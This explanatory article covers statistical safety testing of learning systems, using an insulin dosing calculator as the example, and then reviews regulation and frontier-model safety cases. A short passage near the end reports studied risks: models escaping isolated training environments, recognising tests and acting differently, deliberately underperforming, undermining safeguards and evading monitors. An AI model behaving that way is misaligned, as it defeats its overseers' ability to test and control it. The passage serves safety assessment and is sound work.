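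In simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who chose at random most of the time was, at worst, no help to a learner that trusted the advice. A deliberately misleading expert could leave the learner worse off than with no advice, because the learner inferred from the records that it was in a different world. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that corrects an expert's answers instead of simply adopting them, and its bound includes the errors the learner makes while still learning the corrections. Those errors matter most at a cold start, because the learner has not yet seen where the expert goes wrong.

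In all three approaches, the mentor chooses an action herself, as she would without the software. Many real systems instead ask a person to approve or stop what the software proposes, which can be harder. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself. For example, a clinician who doses safely by habit might approve an unusual schedule of small doses without noticing that they add up to a dangerous amount.

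The models also assume that the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A patient at the table can't wait two hours for a dose. Questions come most often at the start, so a clinic that gives the calculator to 200 new patients should expect about 600 questions on the first day. Answering them at two minutes each would take a clinician 20 hours. Pooling the answers across patients would reduce the number of questions, but the calculator would then have to compare patients as well as meals. This would add age, weight and insulin sensitivity to the numbers describing each case, and the table above shows how quickly extra numbers slow the decline in questions.

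If nobody can answer, the remaining option is to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either follow an existing policy, with potentially unbounded losses, or abstain, which always earns zero and gives it no information. They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have infinite expected regret. Their cautious algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to those the policy already handles well, and its average regret approaches zero if the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. If every input is far from those the policy handles well, no algorithm can guarantee this, and the only safe choice is to abstain every time. Always abstaining may be acceptable for a robot that can stand still, but it would harm a patient who needs insulin.

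## Testing again as the first data arrive

A clinic can't show that a new calculator is safe until some patients have used it. The usual approach is a staged release, in which the clinic gives the calculator to a few patients, collects their results, runs the safety test, and adds more patients only if the calculator passes. But the first patients take part without a statistical guarantee, and repeating the test makes an unsafe calculator more likely to pass at least once.

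### Limiting exposure

Suppose 1,000 patients are due to switch to the new calculator, and each patient's first day on it counts as one trial. Before any evidence exists, the number of patients exposed is the only limit on the number harmed that requires no assumptions. If the true harm rate is 40% and everyone switches on the same day, about 400 patients will have low blood sugar. If only 36 switch, about 14 will, and no more than 36 can. Switching fewer patients at first limits how many are harmed, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm is.

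Suppose the clinic goes on to a second stage only if none of the m₁ patients in the first stage is harmed. With a harm rate of h, the expected number harmed in a second stage of m₂ patients is

m₂ · h · (1 − h)^m₁,

where the last factor is the probability that the second stage happens at all. After a first stage of 36, the other 964 patients can expect at most about ten cases between them, whatever the harm rate, and at most about two if the rate is above 10%. In general the figure is never more than m₂/(2.7 · m₁). A clinic that makes each stage ten times as large as the previous one should therefore expect fewer than four people harmed in each new stage, however large the stages become.

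Unlike the cap on the first stage, this result assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. It also requires that no cases of the harm occur, which makes sense for rare and severe harms. This would be too strict for low blood sugar, because even with a good calculator, at least one of 360 patients would almost always have it on a given day.

The clinic can reduce exposure further by starting one patient a day and stopping at the first harm. With a harm rate of 40%, it would expose two or three patients on average and harm one. However, a safe calculator would need 36 days to get through a stage that could have taken one day. Clinical trials make a similar trade-off. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* notes that large trials now routinely include interim analyses, partly because stopping early for adverse effects limits the number of people exposed.

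The doctor can check for harm as often as she likes without using up any of δ, because δ limits only the chance of approving an unacceptable policy. Repeated checks raise that chance when any one of them can lead to approval.

### Second chances

If the doctor tests an unacceptable policy ten times, each time on fresh data and with δ at 5%, the probability that it passes at least once can be as high as

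1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The figure is the same if the developer makes a small change after each failure, as long as every version is still unacceptable.

Extending a test has a similar effect. The doctor's tests of 29, 46 and 61 days, which allow zero, one and two harmful days, are each valid if planned beforehand. But if she plans for 29 days, sees a harmful day, and continues to 46 days and then to 61 if necessary, a policy with a harm rate just above 10% passes at one of these three points about 9% of the time. Bongers explains in a 2026 article in the research magazine *ERCIM News* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid when the sample size doesn't depend on the results. An analyst who collects more data because the first results were inconclusive breaks this condition.

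The 2015 marketing paper by Thomas and colleagues includes an algorithm, Daedalus, that tests repeatedly. It collects records under the best policy approved so far and uses them to look for another improvement. On a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, Daedalus reached an average score of 0.70 to 0.86 with 200 episodes and approximate bounds, compared with about 0.6 for testing a single batch. Daedalus did better because it gathered its later records under better policies.

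However, its δ applies to each round separately. The paper gives 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds, which seems to be a misprint for kδ, since each round can add as much as δ. The version used in the experiments also reuses old test data, even though those data influenced which policies it tests next. The researchers argue that the effect of this is small compared with how conservative their bound is. In the car task, the measured error rate stayed below 0.6%, which supports their argument for that task but isn't a guarantee.

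### Dividing δ among the tests

The doctor can keep the total failure probability at 5% by giving each test a share of it. One schedule allows test number k a failure probability of

δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), successive terms partly cancel, and the shares add up to at most δ however many tests she runs. The probability that any unacceptable policy ever passes is no greater than this sum, so it is also at most δ.

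With a 10% limit on the rate of harm, a test that passes only if it observes no harm needs n observations, where n is the smallest integer for which 0.9ⁿ ≤ δₖ. The table compares this schedule with one that halves the share each time.

| Test | Harm-free trials with δ/(k(k + 1)) | Harm-free trials with δ/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36 | 36 |
| 2nd | 46 | 42 |
| 3rd | 53 | 49 |
| 10th | 74 | 95 |
| 100th | 116 | 687 |

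A single test would need 29 trials, so the option of testing again adds seven to the first test. Halving requires fewer trials for the second and third tests, but the number soon becomes large. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) similarly notes that a schedule as steep as 2ᵏ gives later confidence bounds a level of practically 100%, which makes them correspondingly wide. If the doctor knows she will run at most ten tests, she can give each one δ/10, and each will then require 51 harm-free trials.

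Every test needs fresh trials, and k has to include the failed tests as well as the successful ones. A developer who reports only the final test, at a δ of 5%, makes the 40% error described above.

Clinical researchers use similar schedules for trials with a planned maximum size. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes spending functions, which set how much of the permitted error a trial may have used by each stage. One function, modelled on a design by Pocock, uses 62% of the permitted error by the halfway point. Other designs, following O'Brien and Fleming, require much stronger evidence early on and leave most of the error for the end. In both cases, each analysis can reuse all the data gathered so far, but the timing of the analyses must not depend on the results.

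### Bounds that hold at every look

A confidence sequence removes the restriction on timing. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold together with a stated probability. For upper bounds U₁, U₂, … on a harm rate h, the requirement is

Pr(h ≤ Uₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary bound satisfies this for any single t chosen beforehand, but the probability that it fails at some other t can be much higher. With a confidence sequence, the doctor can check the results after each patient and stop whenever she wants, and the bound will still be valid.

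Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 and derive several practical versions. One can be written as a formula. For outcomes that are either harmful or not, with an observed harm rate of ĥ after t trials, it becomes

Uₜ = ĥ + 0.85 · √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(5.2/δ))/t].

The proof divides time into periods of increasing length and gives each a share of δ, much as the doctor did with her separate tests. The table compares the resulting margins, in percentage points for δ = 5%, with those of Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for only one look at the data.

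| Trials | Hoeffding, one look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The confidence sequence's margin is about 1.6 times as wide as Hoeffding's. If 6% of trials are harmful, Hoeffding's bound drops below 10% after 937 trials, and the confidence sequence after about 2,480. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only if a simple expression is essential. Another of their versions, which requires numerical computation, stays less than twice as wide as the usual approximate interval over a huge range of sample sizes.

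For yes-or-no harms, the doctor can do better with a sequential test that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. She starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after each harm-free day and by 0.05/0.10 after each harmful day. Each factor is the probability of that kind of day at a harm rate of 5%, divided by its probability at 10%. If the true rate is 10% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ = 20 is at most 5%. She can check the score every day and approve the calculator as soon as it reaches 20.

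Reaching a score of 20 takes 56 days without harm. Each harmful day halves the score, and making up the loss takes about 13 more harm-free days. A policy with a true harm rate of 5% is certain to pass eventually, after about 180 days on average, whereas it would have had a 41% chance of passing the planned 61-day test. If she compared 10% with 0% instead of 5%, the score would reach 20 after 29 harm-free days, but a single harmful day would reduce it to zero permanently. This is the same as the original zero-failure test, so the 27 extra days come from allowing for some harm.

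### Policies that haven't run yet

These methods are more useful with off-policy evaluation, because a clinic can then assess the new policy while the old one is still choosing the doses, and switch as soon as the bound for the new policy is good enough. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this gated deployment in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* and derive confidence sequences for it. These sequences allow the old policy to change as it learns, and they don't require knowing the largest possible weight in advance.

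The second point matters when a policy is unusually cautious with a few people. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000, so the weights are 5 and 1,000. A bound based on the largest weight would be extremely wide, but theirs depends on how much the weighted results vary.

Two of their conditions cause problems for the calculator. First, the old policy must choose at random among all the doses the new policy might give, which excludes records from learners such as Conservative UCB that pick one action with certainty. Second, the mix of patients and meals may drift but must not depend on earlier doses, and an evening dose that lowers the next morning's blood sugar breaks this condition. The bound would then still cover a well-defined average, but not the result of having used the new policy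 all along.

In the experiments in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), such bounds were not much wider than existing intervals that allow only one look at the data, but the paper has no theoretical result on their width. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses the bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues to compare a list of policies. The method drops a policy once its upper bound on performance is below another policy's lower bound, and stops when one policy is left. The sample it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies but with the inverse square of the gap between the best two, so halving that gap roughly quadruples the data needed. The method requires each policy's average result to stay the same over time. If all the candidates are bad, the last one left may still exceed the doctor's limit, so she would have to apply a separate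 bound on harm.

Bongers and two co-authors are extending confidence sequences to general reinforcement learning, where today's action can affect tomorrow's state. In a simple grid game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the new sequence kept its overall error rate below the permitted level. The paper behind the article is still in progress. The bounds are asymptotic, so they are only approximately valid, and only for large samples. An algorithm that used them would be quasi-Seldonian, and least trustworthy just after a cold start, when samples are small.

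### Harm that shows up late or never

All of these tests assume that the doctor knows which trials were harmful, but some harms take time to appear. High blood sugar, for example, can damage the eyes for years before anyone notices. Suppose a harm takes 30 days to appear and the clinic starts five patients a day. The clinic will have exposed 150 patients before it knows how the first ones fared. If the doctor counts patients as unharmed while waiting for their results, the calculator can pass its 36-trial test in eight days, before any harm could have appeared.

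She can detect this by grouping patients by starting date. If harm is arriving late, recent groups look safer than older ones, and a group's harm count rises when she checks it again a month later. The remedy is to count a trial only after its full observation period ends, and to start new patients slowly enough that the clinic never has more patients awaiting results than it is willing to put at risk.

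In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) build this waiting into a Seldonian algorithm called ELF. Their example is a bank that has to protect a disadvantaged group's savings two years after each lending decision. ELF reweights the records of an existing model to estimate how a new one would affect those savings, then runs the usual safety test. The researchers acknowledge that by the time the bank has the outcomes, its data are at least two years old and its customers' circumstances may have changed.

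Other harms are never recorded. *Nonsevere Hypoglycemia Episode Clinical and Economic Outcomes* cites a survey in seven European countries in which 65% of people with type 1 diabetes rarely or never told their doctor about low blood sugar. It also cites a US study in which only 25% of patients reported an episode to a health professional. Patients may not notice an episode at all. In *Feasibility of continuous glucose monitoring in an acute geriatric unit*, sensors recorded 61 episodes among 52 patients, none of which caused symptoms.

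If patients report only a quarter of harmful days to the doctor, a calculator with a harm rate of 12% appears to have a rate of 3% and passes a 29-day test about 41% of the time. More data of the same kind will make her more confident in the wrong figure. She can detect the underreporting by giving sensors to a random sample of patients and comparing the readings with their own reports. If she then knows that patients report at least a quarter of harmful days, she can lower the limit on reported harm from 10% to 2.5%. If she planned only one test, it would then require 119 days without a report instead of 29.

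### Conditions that drift

A patient's response to insulin can change over months. Suppose a calculator's harm rate rises steadily from 2% to 12% over 500 days. About 35 days will be harmful, which gives an exact binomial bound of 9.2%, so the calculator passes just after its harm rate has become unacceptable. A confidence sequence has the same weakness. The version by Howard and colleagues remains valid when the harm rate changes, but it then bounds the average rate so far. The doctor can see the drift by splitting the record by date, since she would expect about three harmful days in the first 100 and 11 in the last 100.

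*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian approach to such changes. Its method, SPIN, reweights the records to estimate how well each policy would have done at each point in the past, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. To estimate how far off the forecast might be, SPIN repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. A new policy replaces the existing one only if the lower bound on its future performance exceeds the upper bound for the existing policy.

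The researchers compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that assumes nothing changes. One test used a simulated shopper whose tastes changed seasonally at one of three speeds. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, the other algorithm chose a policy worse than the existing one in 19.8% of cases at the slowest speed, 15.3% at the middle speed and 11.9% at the fastest. SPIN's rates were 4.7%, 6.4% and 6.6%. In a diabetes simulator with changing insulin sensitivity, the two algorithms improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

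Slow change was the most dangerous for the ordinary algorithm, because it could be highly confident in estimates that were wrong. Fast change made its estimates so noisy that it seldom had enough confidence to replace the existing policy. A doctor therefore shouldn't ignore drift just because it is gradual. When nothing changed, SPIN improved on the existing shopping policy by less than the ordinary algorithm did (0.62 against 0.85).

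SPIN's guarantee is approximate for any finite amount of data, and it assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend unaffected by past actions. A sudden break, such as a faulty batch of insulin, violates this assumption, and forecasts from earlier records would not predict it. The clinic therefore has to keep monitoring the calculator after it has passed its test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using the failure rate established in testing as the baseline for a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave the tested range.

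The doctor can build a simple monitor by reversing her score. She doubles it after each harmful day, multiplies it by 8/9 after each harm-free one, and raises an alarm at 20. This compares a harm rate of 20% with one of 10%. If the true rate never exceeds 10%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. This limits false alarms but not how long a real problem can go unnoticed. If the rate is 20% from the start, the alarm comes after about 73 days on average. But if the calculator runs for 500 days at 5% before the rate rises to 20%, the score will have fallen so low that the alarm would take more than 900 days from the rise. She should restart the score regularly, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

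### Early users and later ones

The first patients to try a new calculator may be volunteers who check their blood sugar often and correct a falling level themselves. Suppose the harm rate is 1% for them and 15% for everyone else. There is about a 70% chance that a first stage of 36 volunteers will pass with no harm. If the clinic then adds the other 964 patients, about 145 of them will have low blood sugar on the first day, compared with the ten calculated earlier for patients who are all alike.

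The clinic can tell this apart from drift because the harm rate jumps when a new stage begins, while the original patients do as well as before. Drift would make the original patients' results worse too. To avoid this problem, the clinic can draw each stage at random from everyone who is due to use the calculator. If many of the selected patients refuse, the test covers only the kind of patient who agrees. Reweighting the records by group can correct for known differences such as age, but the clinic probably hasn't recorded how carefully its patients watch their blood sugar.

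Patients who leave can also distort the results. If those who have a bad first week go back to their old calculator, the harm rate among the remaining users falls even though the software hasn't improved. The doctor can check for this by calculating the rate for everyone who started, including those who left.

### Updates between tests

Correcting a fault after the first stage creates a new policy. If the old and new versions have each had 18 harm-free days, the doctor can't count 36 for either. At the first test's failure probability of 2.5%, the upper bound on the new version's daily chance of harm is 18.5%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which describes a monitor for automatic control systems, addresses this by keeping the policy fixed during each monitored episode and making any updates between episodes.

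Even if every update gets its own test, the software can slowly get worse. Suppose the clinic accepts any update that raises the rate of harm by at most one percentage point over the previous version. A calculator that starts with a 5% rate of harm could reach 11% after six updates that each met the rule. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. It occurred regularly in the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) when the approval rules didn't control the error rate. Rules that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

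The doctor can spot bio-creep by listing the harm rate for each version in order, or by comparing the latest version with the first. She can prevent most of it by testing every version against the same 10% limit and continuing to count k from one version to the next. If she restarted the schedule with each update, each of ten unacceptable versions would have up to a 2.5% chance of passing its first test, so the chance that at least one passed could reach 22%.

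Repeated tests of this kind are hardest when the software and the patients change together. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that standard procedures for a series of tests control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. If the patients are changing, each version has to pass a test on recent patients, which takes time. If the developer updates the calculator every month, no version will complete a 36-day test.

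## Judging a claim that a system is safe before use

A regulator, auditor or hospital buyer usually sees only a developer's claim and the evidence attached to it. No safety test can pass without data, so a claim about a system that nobody has used yet must rest on something else, which the assessor has to identify. The seven questions below are in order because each answer depends on the earlier ones. For example, a confidence level is meaningless until someone has defined the harm it refers to.

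### Questions for the developer

1. What counts as harm, and who chose the definition? Two people reading the same record should label it the same way, and the developer should have fixed the definition before seeing any results. The assessor should also ask which harms it leaves out, and whether the people who would suffer them had a say.

2. What are the harm limit and δ? The developer should state the two separately and give the limit a unit. If a calculator may cause low blood sugar after 10% of meals, a patient who eats three meals a day could have it on 27% of days.

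3. What does the probability range over? It helps to ask what would change if the developer repeated the whole exercise. If only a simulator's random numbers would change, the claim is about the simulator. If nothing would change, the figure is probably an expert's opinion.

4. Which data or assumption stands in for the missing batch? The answer may be an older policy's records, other patients, a simulator, a prior or a mentor, but it can't be "none". For each assumption, the developer should name an observation that would prove it false and say whether anyone has looked for it.

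5. What happens when the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF)? Users will then do something else, and the assessor needs evidence about that too. The developer should also disclose how many tests have failed.

6. When will the developer test again? The answer should cover updates, new groups of patients and gradual change, and give each test's share of δ.

7. What triggers withdrawal? A usable answer includes a number, a person with the authority to act on it, and something for patients to use the next morning. A developer who picks the number after a bad first week has a reason to set it too high.

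### Two claims about the insulin software

Suppose a clinic's managers receive this (invented) claim from the team that is introducing the calculator:

> We call a day harmful if a glucose sensor reads 70 mg/dL or lower. Our doctors and patients chose this definition and decided that at most 10% of adults may have a harmful first day. We drew 70 adults at random from those due to switch to the new software, and decided beforehand to continue only if no more than two had a harmful first day. Two did, so we continued. A version that breaks the limit passes this test at most 2.5% of the time, and the chance of ever approving such a version, across all tests, is at most 5%. We had no earlier data to show that the software was safe for the first 70 patients, so a nurse watched their readings and treated every low. If the test had failed, these patients would have returned to the old calculator.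 We test each new version on new patients. The head doctor withdraws the software if anyone loses consciousness or if our monitor goes off. The monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

This claim is sound because it is narrow. It gives the first 70 patients no statistical guarantee and relies on the nurse to protect them. The probability is over random draws of adults from one list, so the result doesn't cover children, other clinics or any particular patient. It also covers only the first day on the software and leaves later days to the monitor. The arithmetic is also correct. If the harm rate were just above 10%, two or fewer of 70 patients would have a harmful day about 2.4% of the time. A test of the next version that again allowed two harmful days would need 83 patients, because its share of δ is smaller.

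An assessor should still ask how often the old calculator causes low blood sugar, since patients would return to it after a failure. She should also check that the nurse treated lows only after the sensor had recorded them. If the nurse corrected doses before then, the trial tested the software and the nurse together.

A rival company's claim is shorter:

> Our calculator is 95% safe. In our latest trial, users reported low blood sugar on only 5 of 100 days, so doctors can be 95% confident that it meets their 10% limit. Monthly updates will make it even safer.

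The company treats its share of days without reported harm, 95%, as a confidence level, but confidence also depends on how many days were observed. A calculator with one harmful day in 20, five in 100 or 50 in 1,000 is "95% safe" in the company's sense, yet the exact binomial upper bounds on the harm rate at δ = 5% are about 22%, 10.2% and 6.3% respectively. With 100 days, the calculator narrowly fails the doctor's test.

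The company's wording raises further problems. Users "reported" the harmful days, and if they reported only a quarter of them, the real number was about 20. The word "latest" implies earlier trials. If two of those failed, the third could have at most two harmful days in 100 to pass under the δ/(k(k + 1)) schedule. The company also doesn't say how many people supplied the 100 days, and five volunteers observed for 20 days each would be much weaker evidence than 100 patients. Because the system is updated monthly, doctors would soon be using a version that wasn't in the trial.

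### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Existing rules cover some of the seven questions, although neither of the two sets described here requires a Seldonian guarantee. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how their providers must manage risk. The provider must test a system before it goes on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, so the provider can't choose the pass mark after running the test.

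The provider must also identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Article 9 doesn't set any thresholds or define "probabilistic threshold", which could mean a limit on the harm rate, a required confidence level or both. Suppose two providers each set a threshold of 10% before their trials and observe six harmful days in 100. The first passes because it compares the threshold with the observed rate of 6%, while the second fails because it uses the exact upper confidence bound of 11.5%. Both could say that they tested against a metric and a threshold fixed in advance, so an auditor has to ask which quantity the threshold applies to.

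Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify an acceptable level, who makes the judgment, or a minimum amount of data. Providers may test a system in real-world conditions, under rules in a separate article, which is one way to obtain a first batch of data. After release, they must continue risk management throughout the system's life and evaluate any further risks that monitoring data reveal. Article 9 doesn't specify when a system must be withdrawn, because other chapters of the Act deal with serious incidents and enforcement.

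These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reported when the EU adopted the text that the date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the second group, so insulin software that counts as high-risk could reach patients for almost two more years without an Article 9 test, though the EU's medical-device rules already apply to it.

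Providers already subject to such rules may combine the two risk processes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the Commission's guidelines on that provision as still to come, so how this will work is unsettled.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. For software that learns, this could mean an application for every update. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, updates that follow the plan need no new application.

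The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes what a change control plan should contain for devices that use AI. Its recommendations are not binding (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). A plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, a protocol for developing and testing the changes, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the protocol covers statistical plans, monitoring in real use and criteria for rolling back an update.

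Two of the recommendations resemble parts of a Seldonian algorithm. The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data, just as the safety data must stay out of the search, and should generally come from different sites. An update that misses its criteria can't go ahead under the plan, but the manufacturer may leave the authorised version in use, so that version serves as the baseline after an NSF. The plan has legal force, although the guidance does not. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

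The guidance also allows software to adapt to individual patients, as a bolus calculator might. The plan should then state which local conditions justify a change and how often changes will occur. The FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. For example, a plan could let the calculator adjust a patient's dose by up to 10% and require a new application for anything larger.

The plan's main limitation for a cold start is that it covers later versions. The guidance doesn't change the standards for authorising the first version, which depend on the route to market. Under the common route, 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Like a Seldonian constraint relative to a baseline, this doesn't put an absolute cap on harm. Where no comparable device exists, the De Novo route requires "reasonable assurance" of safety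 and effectiveness. That standard doesn't specify a harm limit or a value of δ, so the manufacturer has to propose its own criteria and persuade the FDA's reviewers to accept them.

The assessor of a plan also needs to know whether each update's test has its own 5% error allowance or a share of one total. Bio-creep from one update to the next is a second concern, though the 510(k) rules offer some protection. Another manufacturer that wants to show equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its own device with the version that the FDA authorised before any planned updates. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a new application, that version can become the reference.

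Other countries may follow this approach. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an international forum of device regulators has completed its own document on such plans. The document applies only to software changes.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, face the problem even earlier, because a model can act harmfully while it is still in training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a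 given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, strengthen the isolated environments where they train, and monitor them with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use.

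A statistical bound could support one small part of the case that a system is safe. Suppose a developer gives a model 299 independent tasks that tempt it to break out of its isolated environment, and it never succeeds. At δ = 5%, the chance of an escape is then at most 1% per task. But a run of 100,000 similar tasks could still include 1,000 escapes. The bound also applies only to the version tested, which further training soon replaces. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently, so OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this and setting a level at which it blocks progress.

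The rest of the safety case must address questions for which nobody has a harm rate, such as whether the monitors would notice a new kind of deception. Isolation during testing must also be verified, because developers disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured tests had reached real organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one check, in which teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet from inside the isolated environment. An assessor should ask for the results of such attempts as well as the design of the barrier.

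### For and against numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold is useful mainly because a developer can fail to meet it. A company that has promised only that the remaining risk will be acceptable can call almost any result acceptable. With a limit of 10% of days, a δ of 5% and a named bound, two assessors who receive the same records will reach the same verdict, and neither has to trust the company. Setting a number also makes somebody say openly how much harm patients should have to tolerate. Doctors may dislike choosing a number, but a clinic that refuses to choose one will still accept some rate of harm, without anyone having discussed it.

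One objection is that numbers can look more precise than the evidence justifies. In the sound claim, two harmful days among 70 patients give an upper bound of 9.9% at the test's failure probability of 2.5%. If one sensor fell off during the night and missed a third harmful day, the correct bound would be 12.0%, and the software should have failed the test. The 5% also leaves out the risk that an assumption is wrong. An assessor who thinks there is a 20% chance that the trial patients don't represent the others should put the overall chance of a wrong approval at up to 25%.

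The number may also measure something other than harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text and gives a regulator little information about danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the published values because they come from the company's internal code.

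These are good reasons to print the assumptions beside the number and have someone else check the records, but weaker reasons to drop the number. A verbal judgement depends on the same sensors and patients, and it hides the uncertainty.

A more serious objection is that a threshold covers only harms that somebody has defined and can measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before it joins the tracked categories, which have set capability levels and required safeguards. The risks that models might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their own safeguards were placed in a separate research group, for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. It makes sense not to invent a number for a risk that nobody can measure yet, but a company that passes all its thresholds may not have tested for the worst possible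 harms.

Evaluations done before use can miss harms that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, however strict their pass marks were. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited use. Article 9 has a similar gap before release, since it starts from known and foreseeable risks and relies on monitoring to find the others.

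A threshold is a better reason to refuse approval than to grant it. If the calculator fails the 10% test, the clinic shouldn't release it, however persuasive the developer's other arguments are. If it passes, someone still needs the authority to stop its use because of a harm that nobody specified in advance. For example, a nurse may notice that patients have begun skipping meals because they no longer trust the recommended doses. The calculator could keep passing its test, since the patients' sensors might show fewer episodes of low blood sugar than before.
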